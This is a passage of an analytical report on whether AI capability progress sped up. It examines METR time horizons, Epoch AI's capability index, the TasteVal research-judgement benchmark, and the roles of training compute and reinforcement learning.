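Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks in METR's set. This flat range is a reason to suspect the time-horizon scale itself. In the METR values that Epoch AI used, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5 minutes in March 2023, and the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 30 minutes in October 2024. The frontier was therefore inside the flat range for the whole period around the supposed break.

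But the flat range would not explain a speed-up in late 2024, because it would make progress seem fast in 2023 and 2024, while models crossed the range, and slower afterwards.

METR's published horizons also contain little of this distortion. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of task length, so it draws a straight line across the flat range. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without using their own curve to convert it into minutes. When they rescaled these ability scores to match METR's horizons, the two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart seems to track ability quite well, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

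The remaining mismatch between the ability scores and METR's horizons is small compared with the reported break. The record horizons that Epoch AI reprints have a standard deviation of about 3.6 doublings, so an R² of 0.996 leaves a typical difference of about a quarter of a doubling. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to five adds 0.7 doublings within a year. If the trend in METR's horizons steepens in 2024, the trend in ability scores should steepen too.

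That is an inference from the close match. Nguyen and Fithian did not test for a break on their ability scale, and no one else appears to have published such a test. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's data.

### Could both indices share a fault?

Agreement between METR's series and the ECI is reassuring only if the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Both combine easier tasks with harder ones. If scores on the harder tasks rise more sharply as ability improves, both indices could bend upwards when the best models move on to those tasks, even if ability were improving at a steady rate.

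Suppose ability rises by one unit every year. On short tasks, each unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. On long tasks, each unit multiplies the odds by 7.4, the square of 2.7, because many steps must all go right and small gains at each step compound. A scale that uses the same multiplier for all tasks will show one unit of progress a year when most of the tasks are short, and two when most are long, even though ability is still rising at the same rate.

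METR's original suite combined existing collections of longer tasks with 66 new shorter ones, so this could occur where the two sets meet. Nguyen and Fithian's results do not rule it out, because their models also assume that the chance of success rises equally sharply with ability on every task. Their ability scale corrects for uneven difficulty, which is a separate problem.

The ECI is less vulnerable to this problem because Ho and colleagues estimate a separate slope for each benchmark. A sharper benchmark gets a steeper slope, so its larger score gains need not count as larger gains in capability. However, the fitting procedure penalises large values, which can make steep slopes too shallow and leave part of the effect in the capability scores.

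The content of the benchmarks could also distort the index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is probably biased towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning. If new benchmarks increasingly test step-by-step reasoning, the index will give more weight to what reasoning models do best. Progress would then look faster partly because the meaning of "capability" had shifted towards the newest models' strengths.

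The flat result on WeirdML V2 fits this explanation, since a single benchmark with a fixed set of tasks has no such shift in content. It fits equally well with Epoch AI's explanation that reinforcement learning improved some skills and not others. Low statistical power would also produce a flat result.

However, a shared fault seems unlikely to account for the whole acceleration. To account for Epoch AI's central estimate, the fault would have to nearly double the apparent pace of the ECI, despite the separate slopes, and also produce a 40% speed-up in METR's measure, which is built differently. The gain from GPT-4o to o1, nearly 14 points in seven months, is also larger than the uncertainty in either score. A real acceleration in mathematics and programming, somewhat exaggerated by the choice of tests, is more plausible than a general doubling of progress or no change.

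Researchers could narrow this down using mostly existing data. They could re-estimate the ECI using only benchmarks published before 2024, provided reasoning models don't score near the maximum on them. They could also repeat the search for a break on Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, after allowing ability to affect performance differently on long and short tasks.

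## What appears when progress is split by kind of task and skill?

The indices that sped up in 2024 are weighted towards mathematics and programming, so separate series for other skills could show how widely progress sped up. Researchers have published many such splits, but most show only that progress is uneven. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes capabilities as improving rapidly but unevenly, with especially large gains on complex reasoning in mathematics, software engineering and science. Progress can be uneven because skills differ in level, because they improve at different rates, or because the trend in some of them has a break. The table below uses invented figures for the length of task, in minutes, that models can complete in each of four skills.

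| Skill | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison skill | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Lower level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Steeper slope | 4 | 12 | 36 | 108 | 324 |
| Break after year 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

The skill with the lower level is always two years behind the comparison skill. The one with the steeper slope pulls further ahead every year, but at a constant rate. A forecaster who extended either row from year 2 at its past growth rate would be right about year 4. The forecast would be wrong only for the last row, where it would give 64 minutes instead of the actual 256. To show a break, a study has to compare the slope of one series before and after some date, and few studies of separate skills do this.

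### Levels and slopes across domains

METR's 2025 comparison of domains mainly shows differences in level. METR found exponential trends similar to the one in software, but with very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Such gaps are much larger than the measurement error, as METR reports that the intervals for single models have historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months for its original software series from 2019 to 2025. If two domains both double at that rate, and one has a horizon a hundred times shorter, it is almost four years behind, but this gap doesn't imply that the pace ever changed.

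Growth rates also differ by category. *Think Fast* (June 2026) reports time horizons for models that answer without written-out reasoning. The horizons' doubling times range from 246 days in mathematics and science to 387 days in language and reasoning, or 2.8-fold and 1.9-fold growth a year. Each category has only one doubling time, so these figures can't show whether any category's growth rate changed.

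Cybersecurity has come closer to showing a break. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus applied METR's method with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The longer period includes the shorter one, so the doubling time before 2024 must have been longer than 9.8 months. But as with METR's own series, gradual acceleration without a break would also produce a shorter doubling time in the later period.

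*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a separate cyber series with an estimated doubling time of 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. The estimates were made three months apart and are not rates for two successive periods, so a few strong new models could account for the difference. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, but AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

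Some splits can't show whether skills are improving at different rates. Epoch AI publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the method scales each version to the general index. If mathematics had improved twice as fast as everything else, the scaling would remove the difference. A mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 mean only that a model does better in mathematics than its general level would predict. Ho and colleagues suggest an index with several dimensions of ability, which would avoid forcing every skill onto one scale, but they leave this to future work.

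Other splits cover too few models to search for a break date. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares only four OpenAI models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, on 615 questions about business cases. Over about two years, scores rose by 23.0 percentage points on fictional cases and 23.4 on real ones. Scores also rose on non-numerical questions, which is good evidence that improvement was not limited to quantitative reasoning, at least in OpenAI's models.

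### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

The broadest split by kind of work is in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They used GPT-5 to turn these tasks into concrete examples of about 150 words, each with all the information needed for an answer. They then had 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answer them.

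People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. After quality checks, 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks remained. Raters judged 60% of the answers usable as they were.

Mertens and colleagues asked whether AI progress resembles "crashing waves" or "rising tides". In the crashing-waves pattern, success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, so each new generation of models suddenly masters a narrow band of longer tasks. In the rising-tides pattern, success rates fall gradually, and better models improve on tasks of all lengths together.

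The ratings fit the second description. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate by 6.6 percentage points. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same analysis to METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, four times as much. Models from 2025 outperformed those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same log-odds at every task length.

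Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most job families, so occupations differed mostly in how well models performed overall. Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, counting only the text-based parts of those jobs.

In this study, "gradual" describes how gains spread across task lengths, not whether the pace was constant. Gains that are gradual in this sense can still accelerate. Mertens and colleagues fitted a constant pace to the frontier models, and separate estimates for each quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 follow it reasonably well. Over that time, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to above 70%. But the estimates cover only six quarters, and none of the models is newer than August 2025, so the study provides no evidence about a break in late 2025.

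The test format may also partly explain the flat relationship between task length and success. A job that takes a worker 20 hours often involves opening files, using software and asking colleagues questions. The study had to leave these out and limit answers to 700 words. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should lower success on long tasks and make the curve steeper. But leaving out the files and colleagues could make long tasks easier than they are at work.

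### Why the same progress can have two doubling times

Expressed as a time horizon, the workers' ratings imply a doubling time of 2.7 months, even faster than METR's 89 days. Mertens and colleagues nevertheless prefer to report the change in success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Their reason follows from the equation they fitted:

p = σ(α + δR + β log₁₀ T)

Here p is the probability of success, R is the model's release date in years, and T is the task's length. δ is the yearly gain in log-odds, and β, which is negative, is the loss for each tenfold increase in length. When T doubles, log₁₀ T rises by 0.301. To keep p unchanged, the gain from newer models must make up for that, so

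doubling time = −0.301β / δ

For the frontier models, β is −0.308 and the yearly gain, δ, is 0.411, which gives a doubling time of 0.226 years, or 2.7 months. If β were −1.08, as in METR's data, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of 9.5 months. If the curve were almost flat, with β near zero, even a trivial improvement would add years to the time horizon.

Doubling times from different domains are hard to compare unless success rates fall equally fast with task length in each. A short doubling time may only mean that task length has little effect on success in that domain. This effect could also change over time within a single domain, which would change the doubling time even if success rates on typical tasks kept rising at the same pace.

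### TasteVal's tasks and experts

The clearest test for a break in a single skill is TasteVal, a benchmark of research judgement by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026). They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they measure the last two. AI research also requires writing code, at which models have improved rapidly, so the benchmark separates research taste from coding skill.

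The model being evaluated, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, implements it, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and the Researcher never sees its code, so a new model can't raise its score just by being better at programming. A third language model rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the Coder, and a fourth rejects reports in which the Coder gives research advice.

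The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models from scratch, adapting existing ones, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that developers can't train on them, but they published one task they did not use. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed script then trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts new text in all nine languages.

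Each run has 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip and at most 120 hours in total. The Researcher sees its submissions' scores on one dataset, and its final score comes from another it never sees. Every model attempts each task six times.

For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same Coder under the same limits, with at least two on each task. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and were paid to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The baseline for each task is the best human attempt, which is a higher standard than a typical expert's result.

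### The two metrics

The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach it. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model passed after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model took all 40 hours to reach a final score that the expert passed after 4, its multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers over runs and tasks with a geometric mean.

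The performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of computing time. A deliberately weak solution's score counts as 0 and the expert's final score as 1, so a model whose final score is halfway between them has a performance multiplier of 0.5.

A single expert baseline would measure weak models poorly, because every run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same compute multiplier. The early part of the trend would then look flatter than it was, and a false break could appear once models surpassed that submission.

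To prevent this, Jaffe and Sherburn use GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5 as three reference points. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, treating the experts as if they had been released with Opus 4.8, and convert the result into expert units. If Opus 5 were 1.3 times as efficient as the experts on a task, a model 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5 would score 1.95. They calculate the conversion rates from models that can be measured against both of two neighbouring references. The rates vary up to ninefold between tasks, so each task has its own.

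A faulty conversion could create an apparent break in the trend. But the switches between references fall around the end of 2024 and in mid-2026, well away from the break that Jaffe and Sherburn report. When they repeated the analysis comparing every model directly with the experts, the doubling time after the break hardly changed.

### A break at GPT-5.2

The compute multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. A single exponential trend fits poorly (R² = 0.82), so Jaffe and Sherburn tested for a break at every release date with at least three models on each side. The F statistic was highest, at 26.5, for 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 artificial series without a break produced an F statistic that high.

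Fitting separate trends before and after that date raises R² to 0.96. The doubling time falls from 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54) to 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), a speed-up factor of 4.7.

The test dates the break only roughly. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs and searched again, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of cases and at GPT-5.4 (March 2026) in another 20%. Most of the rest were at Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.7. It is therefore safer to place the break between late 2025 and spring 2026 than on a particular day in December. The interval for the later doubling time already allows for this uncertainty, and fixing the date would narrow it only slightly, to between 2.3 and 4.8 months.

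The study included 20 models, but the trend uses only the 17 that were at the frontier when they came out. Only six of those precede GPT-5.2: GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. They are spread over almost two and a half years, which explains why the earlier rate is so uncertain. The other 11 came out within about nine months. In most robustness checks, at least 91% of the resampled datasets had a significant break, but the share fell to 82% when Jaffe and Sherburn left out the two newest models.

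The small number of tasks, eight, adds more uncertainty than the small number of runs, because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Much of this error affects all models alike, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single score. That is reasonable as long as no task especially suits the newer models.

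Jaffe and Sherburn also ran nearly every reasoning model at the highest effort it offered, and newer models offer higher maximums. Opus 5's score rose from 0.58 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Some of the rise since 2025 may therefore come from longer thinking rather than better judgement at a given amount of thought.

A smooth acceleration is also possible. The scores lie above the single trend at both ends and below it in the middle, as they would with either a break or a curve. A quadratic fitted to the logarithms of the published scores has an R² of roughly 0.94, against 0.96 for two lines, which have two more parameters. The two lines still fit somewhat better after a correction for the extra parameters, but 17 models are too few to tell a break from a smooth acceleration.

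### The same runs without a significant break

The performance multiplier comes from the same runs, but the search finds no significant break in it (p = 0.12). Jaffe and Sherburn fit a single trend with a doubling time of 14.6 months (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8 months). They state in their abstract that this metric shows no acceleration, but a non-significant result can't establish that.

The F statistic for the performance multiplier also peaks at GPT-5.2, with a value of 7.2. Separate trends fitted to the published scores have doubling times of roughly 28 months before that release and 11 months after it. This would be a speed-up of about 2.5 times, but the early scores are too scattered to establish it. In order of release, the six models before GPT-5.2 have performance multipliers of 0.22, 0.29, 0.22, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.37. The final scores may have sped up by less than the compute multiplier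 or not at all, and the data can't distinguish the two.

Part of the remaining gap arises because the metrics measure different things. Scores usually improve slowly late in a run, so a slightly higher final score can take many more hours of computing. Suppose the expert reaches 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model whose final score rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 1.0 doubles its compute multiplier at each step, from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, while its performance multiplier rises by only a quarter overall.

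In the published scores, the relationship between the performance and compute multipliers changes from one pair of models to the next. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the performance multiplier roughly doubled, from 0.29 to 0.60, and the compute multiplier rose 3.5-fold. Between GPT-5.4 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier nearly doubled again, to 1.14, but the compute multiplier rose 11-fold. The compute trend would therefore have bent upwards even if final scores had grown steadily. Time horizons in the labour-market study have the same problem, because a small rise in a flat success curve moves the horizon a long way.

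The compute multiplier is still a valid measure. A laboratory short of chips cares how much experimental computing good judgement saves, and on these tasks that saving has grown faster since about the turn of the year. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the metric because forecasting AI research requires it. But the bend in its trend is weaker evidence that the underlying skill began to improve faster, because the final scores don't clearly confirm it.

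### Against the general index

Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against each model's ECI score instead of its release date. If experimental judgement had kept pace with general capability, the line would be straight even if both had sped up. The line in this plot also bends at GPT-5.2 (p = 0.003). The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before that model and with every 4.6 points afterwards (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8).

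A forecaster who watched only the ECI would have missed this change, as supporters of disaggregated indicators would expect. But the comparison has the same problem as the metric. If small gains in final score now save more computing than they used to, the multiplier will accelerate relative to any index that rises steadily.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put the later rate into a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the model's median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the new rate continues and applies to research inside the leading laboratories.

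### How far the TasteVal result reaches

TasteVal's tasks are easier to check than most frontier research because each has a clear score that takes minutes to compute. The work also fits on one chip, whereas laboratories run many large experiments in parallel. To see how much the clear score matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks. The compute multiplier of Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both fell by half or slightly more, which suggests that hiding the scoring method lowers the trend's level but leaves its slope similar, although two models and four tasks are weak evidence.

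Most of the progress has also come from fairly ordinary ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Stronger runs more often combined or adapted known methods instead of just adjusting settings. The human submissions contained nothing wholly new either. If further gains require more original ideas, the pace since December may not last.

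A related skill, predicting the results of experiments, has improved more evenly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs before seeing the results. The prediction error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. For comparison, repeating the previous score gives an error of 0.61, and unavoidable noise leaves an error of at least 0.21. They describe the decline with one smooth curve and report no break. Good predictions let a Researcher skip experiments, so a sudden improvement in prediction could have helped explain the faster savings in computing.

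Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, come closer to testing whether models can pick problems worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't test. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. Models can thus be better than experts at running a series of experiments but still worse at judging which projects are worth pursuing.

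## What appears when progress is split by what drives it?

A series for one skill can show that progress changed pace, but not why. Analysts therefore try to divide the gains among their sources, such as more computing power for training, better algorithms or data, longer reinforcement learning, and more computing time for each answer. If one of these sources is running out, forecasters have reason to expect a break even before it appears in the overall trend.

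The sources of progress are hard to separate because they interact. Pre-training, usually the largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning follows in post-training. It uses training compute, but much of its benefit comes from teaching the model to write longer chains of reasoning, which also increases the compute used for each answer.

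### Compute and everything else

Ho and colleagues use a simple split with two terms:

C = k log F + b

C is capability, and F is the compute of the final training run in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps). The logarithm is natural. k sets how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for algorithmic quality. In practice b is a remainder, so it also includes the effects of better data and longer computation when the model answers.

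Estimating k requires models that differ only in compute. Ho and colleagues used three of Meta's LLaMA families, each with four models that share a training recipe. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × 2.303 = 0.39 capability units, or about 9 points on the published ECI. They then calculated b for each frontier model by subtracting k log F from its capability, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year across these models.

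If b rises by 0.297 and C stays fixed, k log F can fall by 0.297, so F can fall by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. A capability that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP one year would take about 10²⁴ the next.

The frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year. If the same split applied to it, b would account for just over half of the rise. Compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to explain the rest, which is close to the fourfold growth given in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*.

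### Why a break in b is almost invisible

The sixfold figure depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) |

A lower k means that compute explains less of the past gains and b explains more. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, so the yearly saving could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times. The pace of algorithmic progress could double and the saving would still fall within that range, because doubling the yearly gain in b squares the saving, from about 6 times to 34 times.

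Some of this uncertainty would cancel out in a test for a break, because if compute grows steadily, an error in k shifts the slope of b by the same amount before and after the break. The scatter between models would remain. With the LLaMA value of k, the 95% interval for the yearly gain runs from 0.12 to 0.48, a standard error of about 0.09. Cutting the series in half to compare the two slopes leaves half the models and half the time on each side, so the standard error of the difference is about four times as large, or 0.37. For a test to have 80% power, the change would then have to be at least about 1 unit a year, which is more than three times the average gain, whereas the 2024 acceleration that Ho and colleagues found in capability itself was 0.34.

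k can also change. Suppose an old and a new training recipe perform equally well at 10²¹ FLOP, but k is 0.168 for the old one and 0.20 for the new one. At 10²⁵ FLOP the new recipe is ahead by 0.29 units. An analyst who holds k fixed would record a sudden jump in b worth a full year of progress, although the recipe's advantage depends on the scale of training. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility but had too little data to test it.

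### GPT-5 and the compute that fell

The clearest change in a single driver was in training compute, with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), concluded that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out that February. Earlier generations had each needed about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the reversal seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

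A forecaster who knew about the fall in compute and trusted the two-term split would have expected GPT-5 to improve only slightly on GPT-4.5. Just over five months of average algorithmic progress would add 0.13 to GPT-4.5's capability of 2.09, and the lower compute would subtract something, so the forecast would be at most 2.22. GPT-5 reached 2.65. The comparison exaggerates how suddenly algorithms improved, because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and o1 had already reached 2.28 two months before GPT-4.5. Still, the ECI kept rising while compute, one of its main inputs, fell.

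Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From around September 2024, new reasoning techniques made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the techniques also allowed a model to reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. A developer could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and data, and competition left it too little time.

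The shift began before GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, a rate that would give 56-fold growth over the same period. A chart of the largest runs would have hidden this change because the models with the most compute were no longer the most capable. OpenAI's o3, which used less than three times GPT-4's compute, is 0.91 units ahead of it. Tripling the compute explains at most 0.18 units of that gain, or 0.22 with the highest of the three k values. Compute therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the gain, compared with almost half in the split for the whole frontier.

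The trend in compute also depends on what is counted. F covers only the final training run, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments. A series for all research compute would have risen during the same months that the series for final runs fell.

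Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. The forecast seems to have been right. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training GPT-6 Astra took 90 to 120 days on 100,000 chips and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Epoch AI had guessed that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than $500 million. But Infobae estimated the cost from hourly chip prices, not from OpenAI's accounts.

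### Why reinforcement learning could not keep growing tenfold

OpenAI reported that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, almost certainly meaning compute for reinforcement learning. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute grows a thousandfold in a year. Developers can sustain this growth only while reinforcement learning is a small part of total training compute, as the next table shows for a fixed amount of pre-training.

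| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

The first two tenfold increases together only double the total cost. After that, nearly the whole cost of each increase shows up in the total, just as a small but fast-growing part of a sum eventually dominates it.

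In mid-2025 Epoch AI predicted when growth in reinforcement learning compute would slow. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, its compute can grow only as fast as the budget, about fourfold a year. If it starts at a hundredth of the budget and grows tenfold every four months, it catches up in about ten months. A tenfold error in the starting share moves that date by only five months. If capability rises with the logarithm of this compute, as OpenAI's charts suggest, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning would then drop by 80%, because compute would grow fourfold a year instead of 1,000-fold, and log 4 is a fifth of log 1,000.

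The starting share is poorly known. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the reinforcement learning of its R1 model, or 20% of the pre-training compute. Nvidia used less than 1% for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which has similar scores, and Microsoft used less than 0.01% for Phi-4-reasoning. Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on reasoning written by other models, so their low figures are weak evidence about the frontier. They do show that nobody can infer how much compute went into reinforcement learning from a model's benchmark scores.

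### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) argued that the gains requiring little compute were nearly over. Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against compute. Giving the model 100 times as much compute per answer raised its accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much compute (100 squared). OpenAI's chart for o3 shows a similar rise, from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

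The poor return is plausibly due to how little information reinforcement learning provides per token. In pre-training, a model learns something from every token. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out, in reinforcement learning the model may write more than 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the result was right, which is at most one bit of information.

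Ord then compared the methods with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Matching one such step takes roughly 1,000 times as much compute per answer, and therefore about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning by something like a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total training cost by a million. A chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model had already caught up with pre-training in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning beyond GPT-5.

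That would leave computation at the time of answering, which also has limits. The first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their predecessors, but in Ord's example they used 30 times as many tokens per answer, and users pay for those tokens every time. Two more increases of that size would multiply the price of an answer by 900.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that longer answers are often the more efficient use of compute but argues that the added cost is short-lived. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given capability generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At that pace, a 30-fold increase in cost disappears in one and a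 half to two years. The estimate may overstate the fall in price, since cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

Epoch AI's second, stronger objection is that Ord read his slopes from a handful of points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and that the slopes can change. At much smaller scales, one method of reinforcement learning has more than twice the slope of another. If OpenAI has since doubled its slope on AIME, the 10,000-fold increase in compute shrinks to 100-fold. Developers also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of their costs.

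The headline trend hasn't slowed so far. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the ECI. That is 16 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, the same pace as before Ord wrote. Ord could still be right about reinforcement learning, because its contribution may have shrunk while larger pre-training runs made up the difference. That would fit both Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6 and the reported size of Astra's training. Still, his argument about one driver, though sound, was a poor guide to total progress.

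### Two S-curves and a predicted plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the February 2026 paper that splits METR's time horizon into a base and a reasoning component, turns the same worry into a forecast. For reasoning models its equation is

h = γ₁ · B(d) · (1 + γ₂ · R(d))

h is the time horizon and d the model's release date. B and R are S-curves that stand for the base model and for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. For other models, R is zero. Because the components multiply, their logarithms add up, so a new technology can keep the total close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart while an older one levels off. When no further technology arrives, the total levels off too.

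The paper reports each curve's error in fitting the 15 frontier models in METR's data. The last column of the table gives the AIC calculated from those errors, with the correction for short series.

| Curve | Fitted values | Mean squared error | Corrected AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 | 92 |
| Base and reasoning S-curves | 6 | 204 | 102 |
| One S-curve | 3 | 27 | 58 |

The two-part model has a smaller error than the exponential, but not by enough to justify four more fitted parameters. The single S-curve looks far better than either, partly because it alone was fitted to minimise this error. The error also depends almost entirely on the newest models. Predicting 4 minutes for a model with a 2-minute horizon adds 4 to the sum of squares, while predicting 150 minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon adds 100.

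The estimate for reasoning rests on even less data. At most seven of the 15 models can reason at length, and those were released within 14 months of each other. R's inflection point falls on 6 June 2026, more than six months after the last of these releases. An S-curve well before its inflection point looks much like an exponential, so it is very hard to tell from such data where the curve will level off. The paper presents the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

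The paper's equation still implies an upper limit on the horizon, which later measurements can test. An S-curve of this kind is at half its final height at its inflection point. After 6 June 2026, R could at most double, and B could grow by less than that because its inflection point was in November 2024. The horizon would therefore always stay below four times its value on that date. The paper's forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until early July 2026. That exponential doubles every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes and reaches about 5 hours by then, which puts the ceiling at roughly 20 hours. The single S-curve implies a ceiling below 6 hours, because GPT-5 came out after that curve's inflection point in June 2025 and its horizon of about 3 hours should therefore be more than half the maximum.

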